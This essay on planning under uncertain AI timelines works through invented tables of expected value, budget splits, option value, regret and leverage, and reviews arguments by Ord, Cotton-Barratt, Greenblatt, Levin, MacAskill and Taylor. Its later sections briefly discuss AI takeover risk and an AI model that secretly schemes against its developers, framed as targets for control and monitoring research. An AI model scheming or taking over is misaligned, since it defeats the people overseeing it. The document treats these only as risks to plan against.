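The rule assumes that the plan doesn't change the date. That is reasonable for one university's training programme, but assessing a law that slows AI development requires one forecast with the law and another without it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts seldom show how a decision would affect the outcome. For example, knowing that an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a particular policy would change that chance.

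### When the median is enough

The shape of the forecast doesn't matter if one plan does the most good at every plausible date. For example, a company choosing between two ways to protect its models from theft doesn't need a timeline if one is cheaper, quicker to install and more secure. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022) that better timelines would change few decisions, and he is right about decisions of this kind.

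Whether it matters if AI arrives in 2027 or 2030 depends on the plan. Sarma and colleagues call this "a distinction of limited operational consequence", but a course whose first students graduate in 2029 could help if AI arrives in 2030 and not if it arrives in 2027.

The median can be the wrong number to use even when a plan's cost or value changes steadily with the date AI arrives. Keeping an emergency team on standby might cost $1 million a year until then, so the expected cost is $1 million times the mean wait in years. For the earlier pair of lognormal forecasts with a five-year median, that is $5.4 million under the concentrated forecast and $13.3 million under the broad one. A five-year budget would be about right for the concentrated forecast but much too small for the broad one.

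The median is most misleading when a plan's value changes sharply with the date AI arrives, usually because the plan would be unfinished if AI came early or out of date if it came late.

### Three plans under two forecasts

In this example, a funder with one budget chooses among three plans. The emergency plan installs existing safeguards within months, the medium programme pays for several years of research, and long-term field building trains new researchers. The values in the table are invented. Real values would have to reflect how much influence anyone could have at each date and whether the plan would be ready by then.

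| | Before 3 years | 3 to 10 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance under the concentrated forecast | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Chance under the broad forecast | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Value of the emergency plan | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Value of the medium programme | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Value of long-term field building | 0 | 4 | 12 |

Under the concentrated forecast, the medium programme's expected value is 0.10 × 1 + 0.86 × 8 + 0.04 × 5, or about 7.2. The same calculation for the other plans and the broad forecast gives:

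| | Concentrated | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Medium programme | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Long-term field building | 3.9 | 5.1 |

The medium programme goes from best to worst under the broad forecast, although both forecasts have a median of five years. It would be the right choice if AI were certain to arrive in five years, but under the broad forecast there is only a one in three chance that AI arrives in the period when the programme does the most good.

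In this example, the choice between the emergency plan and the medium programme depends on the chance that AI arrives within three years. The emergency plan does 9 units more good if AI arrives by then and 4 units less if it arrives later, so it is the better choice when that chance is above 4/13, or about 31%. A lognormal forecast with a five-year median reaches that level when its spread is about 1.0, which gives an 80% interval of roughly 1.4 to 18 years.

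Two forecasters who put the chance of arrival within three years at 28% and 34% should make different choices, because the dividing line between the medium programme and the emergency plan falls between their estimates. Two who put it at 40% and 70% disagree far more, but both should prefer the emergency plan. A planner can therefore avoid a lot of argument by working out where the dividing line is before trying to settle the forecast.

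Errors in the values can matter as much as errors in the forecast. If the medium programme were worth 10 instead of 8 for arrival in three to ten years, it would tie with the emergency plan even under the broad forecast.

Planning only for the most likely period can also go wrong. In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, that period was the next US presidential term. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that anyone who treated it as certain would be unprotected against an earlier arrival and would miss the opportunities of a later one. He also warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

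### Why divide the budget?

If the aim is to maximise expected value, the uncertainty in a broad forecast doesn't by itself justify putting some money into each plan.

With constant returns, half the budget does half as much good. Under the broad forecast, a funder who splits the money equally between the emergency plan and field building gets 5.15, which is less than the 5.2 from the emergency plan alone. Any other split also lowers the total. The best decision is therefore to put everything into the emergency plan, even though it leads by only 0.1 and there is a 64% chance that AI arrives after the period it is meant for.

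The main reason to divide the budget is diminishing returns. The first researchers on a project can work on its most promising questions, while later ones have to choose from what remains. If a plan's value grows with the square root of spending, a quarter of the budget produces half of the plan's full value. The funder should then keep moving money between plans until an extra dollar does equal good in each. This makes each plan's share proportional to the square of its expected value:

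| | Concentrated | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 23% | 37% |
| Medium programme | 59% | 28% |
| Long-term field building | 18% | 35% |

Diminishing returns also reduce the loss from using the wrong forecast. A funder who divided the money according to the concentrated forecast would lose only about 5% of the achievable value if the broad one were right, and about the same in the opposite case. With constant returns, the losses would be 12% and 38%, respectively. A funder who can't decide between the forecasts could split the money equally three ways and lose less than 4% under either one.

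How much to hedge also depends on how close the plans are in expected value. Suppose returns diminish only slightly, so that doubling the spending on a plan multiplies its value by 1.87. Under the concentrated forecast, the best split gives about 99% of the money to the medium programme, because its expected value is so much higher than that of the other plans. Under the broad forecast, the best split is still 50% for the emergency plan, 13% for the medium programme and 37% for field building.

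Diminishing returns usually depend on everyone's combined spending. One person choosing a job, or a donor giving a small fraction of the total, barely changes how much good the next dollar does, so either can reasonably focus on a single plan while the community as a whole spreads its efforts widely. Ord says that broad timelines have even more implications for the community's portfolio than for any individual's work.

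### Keeping options open

A planner who expects to learn more can sometimes do better by delaying a commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea for decisions about developing natural land, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that could become farmland. The landowner knows what the farm would earn but not what the forest is worth, and clearing the trees is permanent. A landowner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. Clearing the land now therefore makes sense only if it is better than waiting, which is a harder test than being better than preserving the forest forever.

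This argument is an expected-value calculation that includes the choice to wait, so it doesn't require any dislike of risk. It applies only if the decision is hard to reverse and waiting produces useful information. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the extra value of keeping the option can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole.

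The three plans show how much that information can be worth if the funder can't take back committed money, returns are constant and waiting has no downside. The middle row of the table is for evidence with an 80% chance of correctly indicating whether AI will arrive within three years.

| | Concentrated | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a plan now | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Choose after seeing the evidence | 7.2 | 7.2 |
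| Choose after learning the period for certain | 8.4 | 10.0 |

Under the broad forecast, the funder chooses the emergency plan if the evidence points to an early arrival, and field building if it doesn't. This raises the expected value by 2.0. Under the concentrated forecast, the same evidence adds almost nothing. An early arrival starts out so unlikely that even evidence of one raises its probability only to about 31%, where the emergency plan and the medium programme are equally good.

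But waiting usually has a downside. The OECD notes that delaying action on climate change avoids irreversible spending but allows irreversible warming. AI planners face a similar tradeoff, and it is worst for those with broad forecasts, who have the most to learn by waiting. The broad forecast gives a 13% chance that AI arrives within a year, while the concentrated one gives almost none. If the evidence takes a year to appear, and no plan is in place should AI arrive before then, the expected value of waiting under the broad forecast falls from 7.2 to 6.2, which is still better than choosing now. If the evidence takes three years, it will come too late for the emergency plan to help with an early arrival. The best remaining option would be field building, at 5.1, so the funder should start the emergency plan immediately.

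*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that reversibility is a matter of degree. A funder who can recover most of the money or reassign most of the staff loses little by starting early. Delay helps only if the planner expects to make a better-informed decision later, or if the plan will become more useful.

Starting the more urgent work first sometimes keeps options open better than waiting. Say the emergency team could switch to field building if the AI hasn't arrived after three years, and that starting field building late would reduce its value from 12 to 8 if the AI arrives after ten years. The combined plan is worth 10, 4 and 8 in the three periods. Its expected value is 7.4 under the broad forecast, more than any of the three original plans, but only 4.8 under the concentrated one. The team needs no special evidence to decide when to switch, because three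 years without the AI arriving is enough to rule out an early arrival.

Forethought gives a real-world reason to think such a switch is possible. Preparing for early AI builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. But Forethought also warns that some long-term work loses value when delayed. If the late start reduced the value of field building from 12 to 2, the combined plan's expected value under the broad forecast would be about 5.5, barely better than the emergency plan alone.

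Option value can also turn out to be a minor consideration. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A funder who has only a rough idea of how much good each plan would do may learn more from improving those estimates than from a detailed analysis of when to commit. (Choosing which warning signs should prompt a commitment is a separate problem.)

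### Choosing without trusted probabilities

All these calculations need probabilities, and people making a decision together may not agree on them. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where analysts don't know, or the people deciding can't agree on, which model is right, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. AI timelines easily fit this definition. Lempert and colleagues recommend choosing a robust plan, one that performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, instead of the best plan for a single forecast.

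They measure this with regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a particular future and what the best available plan would have achieved in that future. If AI arrives within three years, for example, the medium programme achieves 1 and the emergency plan would have achieved 10, so the medium programme's regret is 9. The last row of the table assumes constant returns.

| Regret | Before 3 years | 3 to 10 years | After 10 years | Largest |
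|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 0 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Medium programme | 9 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Long-term field building | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| 48% emergency plan, 52% field building | 5.2 | 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The statistician L. J. Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Under this rule, a funder who had to pick one plan would choose the medium programme, even though it has the lowest expected value under the broad forecast. A funder who could divide the money would split it almost equally between the emergency plan and field building, and give the medium programme nothing. Someone who wants to limit regret therefore has a reason to hedge even when returns are constant.

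How much expected value that hedge loses depends on the forecast. If the broad forecast is right, the split loses only about 2% of the best plan's expected value. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, define robustness as this kind of trade, accepting slightly worse expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. If the concentrated forecast is right, however, the split loses about 42%, and more than half of the money goes to field building, whose best period has only a 4% chance of occurring.

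Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that Savage's rule can be too sensitive to unlikely events with large consequences, and they don't apply it mechanically. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a proposed plan does badly. The people involved then improve the plan and repeat the search. The resulting plans usually change as new information arrives. Analysts can also bring in probabilities late in the process, by asking how different they would have to be to change the conclusion.

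That question is useful even to someone who prefers expected value. Suppose a funder isn't sure which of the two five-year forecasts is right and takes a weighted average of their probabilities. The medium programme is the best single plan unless the funder gives the broad forecast more than about 81% of the weight. Members of a group could therefore agree on the plan even if the weights they gave the broad forecast ranged from 20% to 70%.

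### Objections to each method

The central objection to expected value is that a plan can look best under someone's best-guess probabilities but disastrous under others that the evidence doesn't rule out. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, identify this as the main worry behind robust methods. They contrast it with the view of the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change doesn't determine precise probabilities. He still recommends using expected value, because the theory has strong foundations, and advises people to "do your best with probabilities and values."

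Lempert and colleagues raise the more political objection that when several groups have to agree, each has an incentive to choose probabilities that support the policy it already wants. For instance, an AI company that opposes regulation could insist on a late date. But robust methods don't remove this incentive, because the same company could argue over which scenarios are plausible or how bad a result must be to count as a failure.

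Mogensen and Thorstad note that Lempert and colleagues give no rule for what counts as a small regret. A planner who instead sets a minimum acceptable value has no rule for choosing it either, and the choice can change which plans are acceptable in the most periods. With a minimum of 5, the medium programme is acceptable in two of the three periods and each of the other plans in only one. With a minimum of 9, the medium programme is never acceptable, while the others are still acceptable in one period each.

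Their deeper objection is that robust methods may rely on hidden probabilities. To call a plan acceptable in most scenarios, a planner needs a way to count scenarios, and counting them equally is much like assigning them equal probabilities. With a minimum of 6, each of the three plans is acceptable in one period. If the planner splits the last period into "10 to 20 years" and "after 20 years", field building becomes acceptable in two of four periods and ranks first, although nothing about AI or the plans has changed.

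Planners who count probability distributions face the objection that they are implicitly assigning each one a chance of being the true one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible answer, which is that counting doesn't assign such chances if the evidence doesn't make any one distribution correct. They find the objection harder to avoid when planners count individual scenarios, such as dates, because exactly one of them will happen. They also point out that no track record shows that robust methods lead to better long-term decisions, since the long-term results aren't in yet. Thorstad's later *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that institutions can treat many of these methods as rules of thumb for a broad range of problems, which is a more modest claim than that the methods define the rational choice.

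The methods often agree more than this dispute suggests. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared them in a simulation of a town deciding how much pollution to put into a lake. Too much would trigger a possibly irreversible change, but nobody knew the threshold. Three versions of robust decision-making led to similar strategies. One gives up some of the best expected performance to depend less on assumptions, another seeks acceptable results across many futures, and the third keeps options open. Lempert and Collins found that robust strategies may be preferable to the one with the highest expected value when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

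AI forecasts for the next few years draw on measurements that people can check fairly soon, so ignoring their probabilities would waste useful evidence. Forecasts for late dates can't be checked this way, so their probabilities are less reliable. A reasonable compromise is to calculate expected values under several credible forecasts and then look at regret for the late dates. If one plan is best under all the forecasts, the funder can choose it without settling which forecast is right.

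RAND's recent work on AI leans towards the robust approach. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. They add that plans for the harder scenarios are often useful in easier ones. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI development takes, instead of trying to win a race. They also want leaders to have as many options as possible once advanced AI exists.

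However, some preparations will help only at certain arrival dates, however well they are planned. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the investments they recommend would come too late if AI arrived as early as the earliest credible forecasts. In the example, none of the three plans is worth more than 1 for both an early and a late arrival, so only a combination can cover both.

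## Should early dates get more weight than their probability?

The funder's example used invented values for each of the three plans at each arrival date. Real values depend on leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if the milestone arrives at a particular date. The expected-value rule weights each date by its probability times its leverage. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving in the next two years, and work does three times as much good in that case as in any other, those two years should get about 43% of the weight (0.2 × 3 = 0.6, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for all later dates).

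Many people in AI safety think their work has more leverage if AI arrives early, so some plan mostly for the next few years even though they expect AI to take longer. This makes sense if their estimates of leverage are right. But those estimates are guesses, and some kinds of work may have more leverage if AI arrives late.

### Work that only today's people can do

Ord (2014) mostly favoured starting work on existential risks with recruitment and choosing a direction, and leaving work on the problems themselves until later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added that nobody knows how much time there is. Many more people will have worked on making AI safe if it arrives late, but only those working now can help if it arrives early.

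Cotton-Barratt turned this into a formula. Nobody knew whether making AI safe would take ten years of one researcher's work or 100,000. When a problem's difficulty is that uncertain, each tenfold increase in total work adds roughly the same chance of solving it, so one extra year of work matters less the more work there will be in total:

value of early-date work ÷ value of late-date work = (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (relevance of early-date work ÷ relevance of late-date work) × (total work if AI is late ÷ total work if AI is early)

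"Relevance" reflects that people see the near future more clearly, which makes their work on it more useful. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early dates was over three times as valuable as work aimed at late ones, although late arrival seemed four and a half times as likely.

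In a second model, late-date work was instead about one and a half times as valuable as early-date work. This model is based on the assumption that work attracts more work, so someone who increases the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher whenever AI arrives. Crowding therefore no longer counts against late dates. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

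The first result is also fragile. The researchers' estimates of the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, so the answer ranges from 0.46 to 9.9. Cotton-Barratt warned that the assumption about diminishing returns mattered a great deal too. If the chance of success grew with the square root of total work, the same medians would give almost exactly 1. The argument is more useful today than the numbers, because "early" in 2015 meant any time before 2035, which includes most of the dates people now argue about.

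Early dates have more leverage partly because few people are preparing for them, so the formula implies that this advantage shrinks as more people do. On the median estimates, it would disappear once the total work for early arrival reached a third of the total for late arrival. Ord worries that people in AI safety may already be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, but nobody seems to have measured how they divide their time.

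### Greenblatt's case for early dates

In his 2026 reply to Ord, Greenblatt gave several reasons for focusing on early arrival despite having a broad forecast. Like Cotton-Barratt, he thinks early dates are neglected and easier to plan for. An AI built in 2028 would probably come from a company that already exists and use methods researchers already know. He also thinks that people reason better about concrete situations than distant ones, and that most safety work can achieve more if AI arrives early, because early arrival is more dangerous.

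Greenblatt's other argument is that work aimed at early dates should remain fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. A team that builds safeguards for a 2028 model, for example, can adapt them for a 2035 one. Delaney (2026), in *What timelines to act on*, agrees that switching plans from early dates to late ones is easier than the reverse, but notes that some long-term work, such as building a community, needs many years and can't be rushed at the end.

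Preparing for early arrival can also do harm if AI comes late. A company that believes AI is imminent may race to lead the field, hoping to make AI safe, and so bring the danger closer. Cotton-Barratt worried that people who seemed confident of early arrival would look silly if it didn't happen, and would then struggle to get attention for the more likely scenario of late arrival. Greenblatt thinks such harms are usually small but that people should watch for them.

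### Does more danger mean more leverage?

Greenblatt's argument about danger holds only up to a point. Suppose the chance of avoiding disaster, *p*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as total effort increases. A little extra effort then raises *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. Extra effort therefore achieves little when either success or failure is nearly certain.

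An optimist might put the chance of avoiding disaster at 60% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late. Extra effort would then do five times as much good in the early case. For a pessimist who put the chances at 5% and 40%, it would do five times as much good in the late case. Both think early arrival is more dangerous, but the optimist should plan more for early dates and the pessimist for late ones.

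Delaney calls the optimist's strategy "firefighting" and suggests that half of the disasters an optimist expects might come from the earliest fifth of arrival dates. The average risk in those years would then have to be four times the average risk in the rest. The pessimist's strategy is "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for assuming that the next card is one that could still win the game.

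### Three scenarios from Forethought

The fullest reply to the case for giving early dates extra weight is a January 2026 note for Forethought by the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor. It compares three dates for the full automation of AI research.

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies gets there first, and AI improves very quickly afterwards. Governments have done little to prepare, and there is little time to put AI to work on safety.
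- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might, and today's front-runners may have fallen behind. Society has had a decade to get used to AI.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower, so people may have longer to use human-level AI for safety research.

MacAskill and Taylor separate two kinds of benefit that arguments about leverage often run together:

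benefit of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of the future if AI doesn't take over

benefit of improving the future = improvement × chance that AI doesn't take over

The usual argument for giving early dates extra weight is based only on the reduction in risk. But preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a handful of people then seize power, so it also matters how good the future would be without a takeover. To estimate this, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second. Each probability is conditional on AI not having taken over and on the outcomes in the rows above it having gone well.

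| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough of the people in power have good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
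| Value of the future (best possible = 1) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The future is therefore worth roughly 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor think that a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, China's above all, more influence. (Taylor's published probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. That would reduce the 90% to about 75%.)

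These estimates are weak evidence. MacAskill and Taylor write that on a different day they could easily have rated 2027 highest, and that their main point is conceptual. Most of 2035's lead over 2027 comes from the rows on values and reflection, which are the hardest to estimate. Without those rows, the lead falls to about 5%. However, both rate 2035 best, even though Taylor thinks the future will be about four times as good as MacAskill does.

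If the estimates are right, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly manage that, because they can start immediately and few others can help.

Funders have more trouble with short timelines, because there would be too few trained people and established projects to use tens of billions of dollars well. Their money can also grow if they wait. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's funding, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply its resources two to six times. If progress is slower in 2035, funders might also be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research, which is much easier than finding and training people. MacAskill and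 Taylor therefore suggest that direct workers focus on the early part of the next decade and funders on the later part.

The end of 2027 was nearly two years away when they wrote and is now about thirteen months away. People already in the right jobs can still act on the advice, but anyone who needs a year's training first is now closer to the funders' position.

For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent an AI takeover, the risk of takeover is a reason to give early dates less weight. Preventing a coup or improving public debate does lasting good only if AI doesn't take over afterwards. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% in 2027 and 85% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 1.4 times as much in 2045. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for late dates, but they are unsure whether people could achieve as much by then, since the AI safety community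 would probably have less influence over whoever was building AI. Greenblatt says he has more sympathy for this counterargument than for any other. He doubts that much of the effort should go into improving the future, and that late dates have more leverage for such work, but he is very uncertain about both.

### A master's degree, calculated four ways

*Timelines to what?* (Levin, 2026) tests how leverage affects a single career decision. Someone can start a policy job in January 2027 or spend two years on a master's degree first. The degree would make each year of work 40% more useful until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that.

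If we consider only the median date for transformative AI, the end of 2033, the two options tie. Starting now gives seven years of work. Getting the degree first leaves five years, each worth 1.4 years of work without it, which also comes to seven.

Levin then replaces the median with a distribution, and the degree comes out slightly ahead. If AI arrives at the end of 2028, the student loses two years of work by getting the degree. If it arrives at the end of 2036, the graduate's eight years of work are worth 11.2, compared with ten for starting now.

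Both calculations assume that work is worthless once AI arrives. Levin objects that people will make many of the most important decisions after that point, and have probably made some already. It is better to ask when those decisions will happen. In conversation, Greenblatt endorsed a rough estimate that 15% of total importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This distribution is noticeably later than his forecast for the technology. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April, he gave just under a 30% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

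If we weight each period's work by these percentages, starting now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to the end of 2036. Getting the degree first loses the initial 15 but multiplies the remaining 45 by 1.4, which gives 63, so it still has a higher score.

Levin accounts for leverage in the last step by giving work before 2029 three times the weight of work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third of that weight. The last row shows the results rescaled to add up to 100%.

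| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Importance × multiplier | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Share of the total | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

Starting now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63, so starting now becomes the best choice. With these multipliers, the degree would have to double the value of each year's work to match that score.

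### How far the answer rests on the multipliers

Levin says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong". They come from the median answers to a somewhat different question in an internal 2024 survey at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Levin finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones. The table shows the same calculation with other values. A figure above 1 in the last column means the degree comes out ahead.

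| Multipliers (before 2029, 2029–2036, after 2036) | Share before 2029 | Share after 2036 | Degree ÷ starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1, 3 | 3% | 71% | 1.26 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 40% | 1.05 |
| 1.5, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 28% | 0.93 |
| 3, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 13% | 0.70 |
| 5, 1, 1/5 | 59% | 6% | 0.53 |

The degree is the worse choice whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, so this person doesn't need to know whether it is 2 or 5. The multiplier for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree has no effect by then. But someone dividing a large programme of work among all four periods would need a much better estimate, since the share before 2029 ranges from 3% to 59%.

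A planner who can't decide whether early dates have 3 times or 1/3 the leverage of late dates has to estimate how much good the work does at each date, average those amounts, and only then compare them. Cotton-Barratt warns against averaging the ratios themselves because the result can seem to favour either date. The average of 3 and 1/3 is 1.67, which seems to favour early dates, but the leverage of late dates relative to early ones also averages 1.67.

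The calculation may also count some of the danger twice. If people will make the most important decisions in dangerous years, the importance percentages already include the danger, so it shouldn't also raise the multiplier. Yet Levin argues for a high early multiplier partly on the grounds that the situation will become less dangerous as people find solutions. The multiplier should also reflect how valuable the future would be. If effort before 2029 reduces takeover risk three times as much as later effort, but the future is worth 30–50% more when AI comes later, the multiplier falls to between 2 and 2.3, which is still well above 1.2. For someone working to improve the future rather than reduce takeover risk, the right multiplier could be below 1, and getting the degree would be the better choice.

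A new timeline forecast can change the decision as much as an adjustment for leverage. Levin wrote in June, before Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Someone who accepts that date might put 35% of decision importance before 2029 instead of 15%, and reduce the shares for the other periods in proportion. Starting now would then beat the degree by about as much as it did with Levin's threefold multiplier, even with no adjustment for leverage.

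### Leverage matters most to a broad forecast

The shape of the forecast also affects how much these multipliers change a plan. The table applies multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3 to the two lognormal forecasts with a five-year median.

| | Before 3 years | 3 to 10 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: probability | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Concentrated: probability × leverage, rescaled | 26% | 73% | 1% |
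| Broad: probability | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Broad: probability × leverage, rescaled | 71% | 22% | 7% |

Under the concentrated forecast, the middle period still matters most. Under the broad one, the next three years get more than twice the weight of all later dates combined, even though AI will probably take longer than that. A person can therefore expect a long wait and, without contradiction, spend most of their time preparing for a short one. Outsiders may wrongly conclude from these priorities that the person expects AI soon.

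Delaney suggests the simpler rule of planning for the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 30% instead of 50%. This moves the planning date from five years away to about four under the concentrated forecast, and to less than two and a half under the broad one. Delaney admits the rule is very simplistic, since a planner should consider every date. Delaney also thinks people with the same forecast should specialise, with staff at AI companies focusing on the earliest dates and school students on much later ones.

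Giving early dates extra weight doesn't justify ignoring later ones. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, but also rejects plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they take longer.

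## Which research is worth starting if the date is uncertain?

A research project has a finishing date of its own, so its value depends on the chance that the milestone arrives later than that. If the results would be useless afterwards, the calculation is short:

expected value = value if finished in time × chance that the milestone arrives after the project pays off

The table extends the earlier comparison of two-year and ten-year projects to other lengths, using the same two lognormal forecasts with a five-year median. The last two columns show how much good a project of each length would have to do, as a multiple of the good a two-year project would do, to be equally worth choosing.

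| Time to payoff | In time, concentrated | In time, broad | Multiple needed, concentrated | Multiple needed, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 99% | 74% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 7 years | 20% | 41% | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 4% | 31% | 24 | 2.4 |

Delays also do more harm under the concentrated forecast. If a five-year project overruns by two years, its chance of finishing in time to be useful falls from 50% to 20%, compared with 41% under the broad forecast.

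### A book that takes five years

After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought AI was too close for him to write another. In his Forethought essay, he explains why he changed his mind. He allows five years to plan a book, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait at least another year for its influence to spread. He puts the chance that transformative AI comes first at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

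The November forecasts lead to a very different answer. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. A book begun now would have its effect around the end of 2031, so if TED-AI is the deadline, the book keeps at most 35–65% of its value. It probably keeps less, because TED-AI could arrive between 2028 and the end of 2031. If the chance is 50% before 2028 and the hazard rate is 20% a year after that, the chance that the book is in time is 0.5 × 0.8⁴, or about 20%.

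That may be too pessimistic, because Ord's deadline is when AI transforms civilisation, which could come later than TED-AI. With a two-year gap, the book would keep about a 32% chance. The November forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown. If a slowdown is 25% likely and would restore the book's chances to 80%, its overall chance is about 35% even without the two-year gap. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI beyond any human expert before 2029, and someone who agrees with that forecast could still get a figure close to Ord's.

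To match work that pays off immediately, a book that keeps 80% of its value has to do 1.25 times as much good, and one that keeps 20% has to do five times as much. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guessed that a project taking five to ten years would remain someone's best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. Anyone who accepts the November forecast should expect such a project to remain the best option less often.

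Slow projects can do far more good than quick ones because some of them keep growing. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was a new field when Ord first heard about it ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But these are successes chosen in hindsight, and a fair estimate of how much more good slow projects do would also include the organisations and fields that never grew.

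### Agendas with a date attached

*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) sets out research priorities for a world in which AI can replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. That was Hobbhahn's median date, and it looks realistic again after the November revisions. He assumed that a company would follow the plan but accept a delay of at most three months, and that there would be no breakthroughs in safety research, no major treaties and no change in the basic design of AI models.

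One of the plan's minimum goals is to prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The other is to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not successfully scheming (secretly working against its developers). Hobbhahn therefore prioritizes security, monitoring, model testing, research on scheming, and AI control, which is the design of safeguards that work even if the AI is scheming. He gives lower priority to fundamental work on interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), because solving the fundamentals first is "too risky of a bet" on short timelines.

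Even a plan for 2027 includes slow work. Hobbhahn expected some security measures to take a few years to develop, so a company would have to start before they seemed necessary. He thought a company probably couldn't meet the strictest security standard within two or three years, and recommended choosing its most important parts.

A date alone doesn't determine a research agenda, either. One reply to Hobbhahn pointed out that he assumed governments wouldn't react in time. Someone who expected the same date but thought governments might react in time would give more attention to emergency planning, demonstrations of dangerous abilities and explaining the risks to senior officials.

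The table gives rough judgements about five kinds of work.

| Work | Time to payoff | Reliance on today's AI methods | If AI comes sooner than planned | If AI comes much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and monitoring for current models | Months | High | Already in use | The team's skills last, but most tests need replacing |
| Security at AI companies | Months to several years | Low | Finished parts help | Still useful if kept up to date |
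| Policy proposals | Months to years | Low, but they depend on today's leaders | Drafts are ready for a crisis | New governments and companies may need new proposals |
| Training new researchers | Two to six years | Low to moderate | Most aren't ready | Graduates can train others |
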